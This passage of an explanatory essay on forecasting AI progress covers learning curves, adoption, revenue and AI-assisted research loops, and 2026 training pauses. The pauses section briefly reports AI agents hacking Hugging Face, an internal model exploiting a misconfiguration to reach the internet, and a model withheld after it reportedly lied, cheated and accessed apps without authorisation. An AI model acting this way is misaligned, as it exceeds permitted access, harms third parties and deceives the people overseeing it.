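The estimate is less certain than it appears in the table. When Lafond and colleagues let each War Department branch have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the uncertainty range still included the original figure. They also can't tell how much of the effect of "experience" came from research and new equipment, which may have grown along with production. They cite a detailed study of the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, where productivity stopped improving when production slowed, contrary to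 Wright's law.

The half of the fall in costs that the study attributes to time also wasn't wholly due to the technology's own momentum. It covers everything that didn't depend on making that particular product, which in wartime could include government research and skills from neighbouring industries, and war affected those too. The study is therefore good evidence that demand can lower costs, but weaker evidence that the other half of the fall would have happened whatever society did.

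Making a technology cheaper is also different from making it more capable. Wartime factories mostly turned out fixed designs in large numbers, so Lafond and colleagues measured how fast people learned to make the same aircraft with less work, not how fast they learned to make a better one. Other research they review found significant progress before commercial production began, when there were no customers to learn from. That supports forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences for a technology's earliest years.

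### Why slow diffusion doesn't mean slow learning

Long lags and learning from use can easily occur together, though they seem to conflict, because learning depends on how many times the total number made has doubled. Suppose that a million households will eventually buy a new machine, one each, and that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the number made. Cost falls by 59% over the four doublings from the thousandth buyer to the sixteen-thousandth, when only 1.6% of the households have bought the machine. It falls by just 20% while the last 500,000 households buy theirs, because the total doubles only once more.

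If experience deserves only half the credit, those first four doublings still lower the cost by 36%. The learning comes disproportionately from a few early users, when surveys would show almost no adoption. The causal claim depends on how much the technology's makers are learning from those users, so a forecaster can't conclude that the consequences are too small to matter yet just because 98% of households lack the machine.

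### How far AI has spread

AI use has grown quickly compared with that of earlier technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in surveys that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text and images, in August 2025, up from 45% a year earlier. Only about 20% had used personal computers three years after IBM launched its first in 1981.

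The spread looks much less dramatic when measured by hours of use. In the same survey, workers used generative AI for 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Firms were slower than individuals to adopt AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The latest of these figures are from 2025, and use has very probably grown since.

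The gap between 55% of adults and 5.7% of hours is the same kind that Comin and colleagues found for older technologies, between how many people use a technology and how much they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week and a programmer who works with an agent all day both count as users. Comparisons with the personal computer also favor AI, because its users already own the computers and phones they need, whereas a buyer in 1984 had to pay for a machine.

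### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the intensive kind of adoption to be slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that invention, application and diffusion each have their own speed limit. Researchers can improve a method in months, but turning it into a reliable product for a hospital takes longer, and the hospital then has to change its routines, training and rules. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did.

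They put most weight on work where errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of the cases. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly, even if it is much better.

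In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't learn everything they need in a laboratory, and that for consequential tasks they have to learn from real use, which is slow because mistakes hurt people. If so, slow diffusion also holds back capability in those fields, and a forecaster who extrapolates from coding tests will be too optimistic about what AI will be able to do in a hospital. This part of the argument counts against forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences, though the essay is often read as a defence of doing so because it treats progress in methods as a poor guide to effects on society.

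The main reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can do some of the work of adoption itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that fitting chatbots into their work would take companies a lot of tedious effort, but that much less would be needed for a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee does, reads its documents and uses its existing software. On this view, lags will shorten just when AI becomes most capable. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of diffusion as one of three cruxes in the debate about AI's future, along with the limits of current methods and the speed of capability gains.

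The older cases help to show the limits of the reply. Factory owners waited because their steam plants still worked and the new layout required a new building. A software agent needs no new building, so that cause of delay is much weaker for office work, though it remains for anything that requires robots, power stations or data centres. The engineers with the green circuit boards failed because they didn't know what to ask. A capable agent could ask more questions and read the factory's records itself, but it still couldn't have known about the seven problems that arose from events after the machine arrived.

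Greater capability does least to shorten delays caused by other people's decisions. A hospital's insurer, a licensing board or a union may refuse an agent that passes every test, and competition will push software firms to adopt agents long before it puts pressure on any of these bodies. Lags will therefore most likely vary widely, from short ones in programming and other digital work to long ones in medicine, law and construction, and the average lag will not describe any of these fields well.

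That unevenness matters for capability forecasts because AI companies can learn much from one sector that adopts AI quickly. The engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's study had to travel to the factory to find out why the camera had failed. The maker of a coding agent can examine thousands of failed tasks on the day they happen and fix some of the causes in the next version. Programmers are a small part of the workforce, so AI could stay near the bottom of its S-curve in most occupations while AI companies gained experience quickly.

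## How do revenue and AI-assisted research feed back into AI capabilities?

Programmers show AI companies where coding agents fail. They also pay for the agents, and some work for the companies that make them, so their use can improve models in two other ways. In the *revenue loop*, companies spend customers' payments, and the investment those payments attract, on computing power and staff. They use these to build stronger models, which attract more customers. In the *research loop*, developers use their own models to build the next ones, which requires no outside customers.

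### From sales to computing power

Better models have brought in more money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. Anthropic's annual rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, though that figure is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price and OpenAI counts only its own share. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. According to You and Bye, the latest jump may have come from coding agents, which became good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

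The companies spend their revenue about as fast as they earn it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports figures from a securities filing showing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, so sales covered about 97% of its operating costs. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but that was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and had little to do with the cost of building models.

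Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can pay only if sales keep growing quickly or investors make up the difference. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

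Investors can also start the loop before there are any customers. OpenAI used investors' money to train GPT-4 in 2022, when it earned $28 million. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026), worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. A forecaster who watches only sales will miss part of the feedback, because investors respond to what they expect a model to earn.

Revenue takes time to turn into computing capacity. In a late-2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by a larger factor in eight months. An AI company can take a larger share of existing capacity, but it has to outbid other users.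 Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

### What half the money would have done

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much funding and other inputs had contributed to AI progress. Researchers estimated how much slower progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one of five inputs had been available. The inputs were funding, researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, and progress in algorithms.

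Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that each of five inputs to AI progress had been halved. For computing, this meant halving the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, so that a hundredfold fall became a tenfold one. Respondents thought this would have slowed progress more than halving any other input. They thought halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have mattered least, with funding and data in between. But they considered all five inputs important, and the differences were small enough that Grace and colleagues took them as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

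The survey answers support the revenue loop, since funding and computing both seem to matter, but they don't show how strong it is. The inputs overlap, because halving the funding would also have reduced the number of researchers and the amount of data. Many people answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. Cheaper computing is also only partly a result of AI's success, because revenue from video games and phones funded much of the progress in chips before 2023.

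### More computing or better methods?

There is good reason to think that the revenue loop is weaker than it looks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. Larger training runs are the most obvious thing an AI company can buy with its revenue, and they apparently explain less of the progress than people thought.

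Respondents to the 2023 survey said nearly the opposite, ranking algorithms among the least important inputs. Both could be right, since the survey covered the decade before 2023 and Kaplan was writing about the years since.

But better methods also cost money. Researchers find them by running experiments, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Data also costs money. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from collecting and filtering text, and a richer company can do more of both.

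Some methods also give large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a training run 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that discovered this design but couldn't afford the larger run would gain almost nothing from it. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations in their experiments, so they could easily have missed gains of this kind. Scale-dependent methods also make it impossible to divide progress neatly between methods and computing, because the value of each depends on the other.

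Kaplan's statement is therefore strong evidence against revenue improving capabilities by paying for ever-larger training runs. Revenue could still improve them by funding research, including experiments, data and staff. That would probably take longer and be harder to predict, because a company can't be sure when research will lead to a discovery, or whether it will, even if it can readily buy a data centre.

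### Developers as their own customers

AI companies now use AI for much of their own work. According to an Anthropic filing described in Infobae's October 2026 report *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

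These figures are poor measures of research progress because people request more code when it is easier to produce. The second-quarter increase mentioned earlier was only eightfold. The baselines differ, but the company's research is unlikely to have become several times as productive between spring and autumn.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations, describes the method. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or repairing a broken training run. Each month it rated Claude's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request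 and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. The share Claude led was 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July. By August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

Claude also did the rating, so Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. The two agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. But "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart, so the 26% could still be far from the true value even if ratings are usually correct to within one level. The rise over six months is harder to explain by rating error, unless the raters gradually became more generous.

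The work that Claude leads is also concentrated in certain kinds of task. Researchers at Epoch AI drew up a list of 62 tasks at leading laboratories and judged that AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it and launching training runs, but only helps people think when they choose what to work on, divide up computing power or decide which models to release. Choosing well may be the harder part of research to automate, though Claude has improved at a version of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude and human researchers proposed at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

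In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's count, its own research was about halfway to that point in August.

### From a share of the work to a faster pace

A forecaster needs to know how much faster capabilities improve, which the 26% doesn't measure. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish even if they write the code faster.

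Estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's staff about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an improvement about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. The post's own guess is 5-fold, and its interpretation of the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8-fold.

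A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that pace = sᵃ, where s is how many times as fast the staff work and a is how strongly progress depends on them:

| Estimate | Staff speed needed to double the pace | a | Pace if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

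Even people who accept that staff are four times as productive could therefore disagree about whether progress is 30% or 80% faster. The fourfold figure is also doubtful. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey on this subject because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

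From August to October 2026, METR looked for the acceleration in Anthropic's models by examining internal data, testing unreleased models and interviewing staff. According to Globaia's account of the results, the models gained about 15 points a year on a broad index of capabilities before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

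A forecast made in October 2025 by extending Anthropic's trend would have been about 14 points too low a year later. That is a large error for a one-year forecast, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's version of the index.

It is much less certain that AI caused the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

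In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies began to train models to reason at length. According to nostalgebraist, that speedup came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused the later speedup, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same amount.

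The catch-up explanation is plausible, and nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out. It fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It can be tested over the next year. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle at the new level, but if the research loop is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

### What OpenAI's pretraining data show

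In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI, that the best way to follow AI progress is to measure how well models predict text they haven't seen. This measure, called *log-perplexity* or pretraining loss, falls as predictions improve. It covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve problems.

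*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the unnamed model's to a choice among 2.1.

METR analysed results from 13 models that OpenAI had tested on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall as large as the one from GPT-4 to an unnamed model would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in computing power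 reduces the loss by less.

A sevenfold change in this slope doesn't mean that AI capabilities improved seven times as fast, because models with similar loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from later stages of training.

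Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement errors. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published figures may not account for that. The test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

If the fall is real, AI-assisted research could have caused it, but so could delayed human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The curve bends at that same time. Once OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements at once and use computing power it had been unable to use. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

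We can't tell which explanation is right from the published curve, because it shows when models improved but not who found the improvements. Pachocki himself expects the largest effect to come later, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI could test for the research loop by listing the changes that lowered the loss, when each idea arose, and how much AI contributed to it. gw is right if most of the ideas predate useful coding agents.

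### Models that join the two loops

Forecasters had modelled both loops before there was much data on either. In 2023 Tom Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the training power of a model after allowing for better methods:

effective compute = spending on training × operations per dollar × software efficiency

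As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of cognitive tasks, which increases effective compute further through two loops. In the revenue loop, investors see what AI can do and spend more. In the research loop, AI takes over some of the research that makes chips cheaper and software more efficient.

The main inputs are the effective compute needed to perform every cognitive task, the gap between that and the amount needed for 20% of tasks, the growth of investment, and the returns to research. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000. He gave a 25% chance that AI would go from performing 20% of tasks to 100% in less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten.

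The gap is one of the most important assumptions, and one of the hardest to check. A simplified version of the model, with growth rates chosen only for illustration, shows what the loops do to the time needed to cross it. Let operations per dollar grow 1.3 times a year:

| Growth of spending per year | Growth of software efficiency per year | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 |
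| 3 times | 6.25 times | 2.9 |
| None | 2.5 times | 7.8 |
| None | 6.25 times | 4.4 |

If much of the research were automated, software might improve by a factor of 6.25 a year, which is two years of ordinary progress in one. If spending stops growing, the wait almost doubles, but strong feedback from AI-assisted research makes up for nearly all of the delay. If the gap were only a hundredfold, every figure in the last column would be half as large.

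In Davidson's analysis, the returns to software research determine whether the research loop could keep going without more computers. Suppose that software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research ever done doubles, and that AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the research done per year. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.25, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

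The calculation ignores experiments' need for computing power, which would slow the loop. Measured values of r may also be too high. AI companies found their past improvements while their computing power was growing, and methods that work only at scale would stop helping if that growth stopped. In the 2026 article mentioned above, Davidson accepts this objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

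Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues published in 2025, connects AI to the whole economy. Like Davidson's model, it combines computing and better algorithms into effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that machines perform. Output then depends on how well machines, workers and ordinary capital can substitute for one another. The largest difference is in how investment is set. Davidson assumes a rate of spending growth, whereas in GATE a forward-looking investor divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximise people's welfare over time. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive.

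With GATE's standard settings, the optimal investment in AI is many times what companies actually spend, and economic growth rises far above its historical rate as machines take over more tasks. This could mean that the world is investing too little, or that real investors know something the model leaves out, such as the risk that automation will be much harder than expected. The result depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires and on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. Neither model can settle those assumptions, but users can change them one at a time in both, and both models calculate capability instead of taking it as an input.

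### Will the public see the best models?

Many economists and some AI researchers expect capability and public adoption to rise together. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research is a small part of the economy and takes far more than coding and reasoning. They argued that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it should also be able to do many other jobs, and companies will have a strong incentive to sell it for those. On this view, a forecaster can track capability by watching sales, because a laboratory needs its customers' money and so can't develop AI far beyond what they use.

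*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicts the opposite. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its strongest models for its own research and releases weaker ones months later. The internal models speed up the research, so the gap between them and the publicly available models keeps growing.

The events of 2026 fit parts of both views. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, so it was not keeping its progress to itself, and its revenue still fell slightly short of its costs. But METR found a faster trend when it counted unreleased models, and OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than any it has released. Both views may have done well so far because coding agents are the product customers have paid most for and also the tool AI researchers find most useful. The two views will predict different things if AI next gets good at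 something that helps a laboratory but sells poorly, such as choosing which training experiments to run.

The feedback depends mainly on whether computing power or researchers' time limits AI research. If computing power is the limit, laboratories need revenue from customers to buy more of it. If researchers' time is the limit, a laboratory can use a good enough model internally to do more of the research. Kaplan's remarks support both possibilities, since he credits methods with most of the recent progress but calls computing power the most important resource for finding them.

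A laboratory's lead over the public can grow even if it always releases its models after the same delay. With a six-month delay, the public is behind by a year of progress at the old pace if AI is now progressing twice as fast, and by two and a half years if it is progressing five times as fast. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, fitted its model to METR's results in November 2026. Globaia reports that 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old pace if the recent speedup was a single jump, but four or five if AI-assisted research is feeding back into AI progress. METR's evidence isn't enough to tell which is happening.

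The argument about what the public will see matters for forecasts of jobs and growth, but the causal claim doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's researchers using Claude is adoption by any ordinary definition, and their use of a model could affect when the next one arrives even if the first is never released. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A national survey of AI use would barely pick up the researchers who direct them, but if METR is even roughly right, these few users have done more to speed up AI than hundreds of millions of others.

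The research loop is also fast. In the two-equation example from the third section, feedback took three years to begin affecting capability because society was slow to respond, but a laboratory can use a new model for research the day training ends. The loop hardly existed before 2025, so a trend fitted to earlier years doesn't reflect its effect.

A forecaster could try to keep the forecasts separate by treating a laboratory's use of its own models as part of how capability grows, and counting only customers, investors and governments as society. This is sensible, and over a year or two it may even work, because contracts like Anthropic's fix much of the computing supply in advance. But forecasting capability would still require looking at use. The forecaster would have to find out how much of the research AI is doing, how much AI speeds it up, and whether the laboratory can pay for the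 computers it has ordered.

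## How do regulation, pauses and published forecasts change the trajectory?

If a laboratory's use of its own models speeds up development of the next ones, interrupting that use should slow development. In 2026 the US government and OpenAI both caused such interruptions. Their effect on a capability forecast depends on whether they delayed training, internal use or public release. Halting training affects the capability trend immediately, while a ban on release can leave it unchanged for months.

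### What the interruptions of 2026 delayed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it had a licence. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

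The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, so it restricted internal use as well as release. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reports that on 26 June the department exempted those employees and some "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. The order did not bar Anthropic from training new models.

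OpenAI's first slowdown began in July, after its AI agents hacked the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company also stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters until it had built a safer way to do so. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller research jobs were still on hold.

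In September an internal OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Internal use of those models also resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

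During that halt, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company would not release the model at all. The difference mattered little because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That was about two months after GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

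| Case | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No delay | Foreign staff lost Mythos 5 for 14 days | 14 days for some users of Mythos 5, 19 days for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's summer slowdown | Two weeks for some reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | Some research jobs stopped for weeks | No delay announced |
| OpenAI's autumn halt | 11 days | 11 days | No delay announced |
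| GPT-6.1 Astra | No delay announced | No delay announced | Never released, but a successor followed in November |

Some effects outlasted the interruptions. According to Bove, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

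### Did the capability trend bend?

No slowdown is visible so far. The line that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's pretraining loss does not bend after February 2026. But OpenAI's summer pause was in reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect, so the pause probably would not have affected that line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices, which do reflect reinforcement learning, also show no break in trend.

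The pauses were also too short to see. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete, reports that the length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress and nobody had caught up afterwards, the length would now be

2^(−25/106) ≈ 0.85

times what it would otherwise have been, or 15% shorter. METR can't measure a single model that precisely. It estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from about one hour to four and a half.

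Even much larger changes don't appear on every measure. Epoch AI found a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. So the lack of a visible bend in 2026 is weak evidence that the pauses had no effect.

A laboratory can also catch up after a pause. Researchers keep having ideas while a training run is delayed, and can apply them all at once when it starts, as gw thinks OpenAI did in spring 2026. A jump would then follow the slowdown after a pause, making the pause even harder to see in the trend.

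A small permanent increase in computing costs could delay progress more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If it covered everything, and progress were proportional to computing, OpenAI would make ten months' progress each year and lose two. The true loss must be smaller, since monitoring covers only part of the work and progress also depends on other things. But even half that loss would exceed the 25 days of pauses. OpenAI's competitors may also not have this added cost. When OpenAI announced the summer slowdown, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

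A stronger brake is under discussion. Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining record partly to help AI companies agree on shared limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The date of crossing would then be

date = the later of (when the company can build the model, when it meets the safety milestone)

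If a company could build a model in March but isn't allowed to until it meets a safety milestone in September, a forecast that perfectly extrapolates technical progress will be six months too early. Forecasting capability would then require forecasting safety research too. A limit on pretraining loss alone wouldn't fully constrain capability, because a company could comply with it and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

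### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls have lasted for years, and they affect both the training and the use of AI models because the same chips do both. Of all AI policies so far, they are the most likely to have changed a capability trend.

Epoch AI estimated that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones. This gap is the most the controls could have set back China's best models only if Chinese companies would otherwise have been level with American ones, and nobody knows whether they would have been. American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

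The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, can be read as evidence that US export controls on chips failed or that they held the company back. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says it trained a model close to the best available on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which critics of the controls took as proof of failure. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the US government didn't restrict it until a year later, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about the tighter rules. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on chips, not money.

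Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The policy also changed repeatedly in 2025. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in the summer, and said in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

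Judging by this evidence, the controls probably set Chinese developers back by months rather than many years. They may also have pushed those developers towards methods that need less computing, which would offset part of the delay. Forecasters can't assume the controls will stay the same, because the government changes them in response to Chinese progress, lobbying and trade talks.

### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

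A few years is a short time to judge a response to a technology. Two older cases show what can happen over decades.

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, including every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973 and then grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed so many power stations. Orders had collapsed several years before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the decline.

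Reactor construction costs had also risen steeply. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. "Soft" costs such as supervising labour caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to contain radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase.

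Regulation and cost are linked here, because a rule that changes halfway through construction makes workers redo what they have built, and the expense is recorded as labour and supervision. Still, high costs were not inherent in the technology. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), compared seven countries and found much milder increases in many of them, and falling costs in South Korea. American rules, construction management and the mixture of many designs all probably contributed to the steeper increase in the United States. A reactor that was feasible at one price in 1970 was no longer feasible at that price ten years later, so a forecaster who assumed that capability only moves forward would have got the direction wrong.

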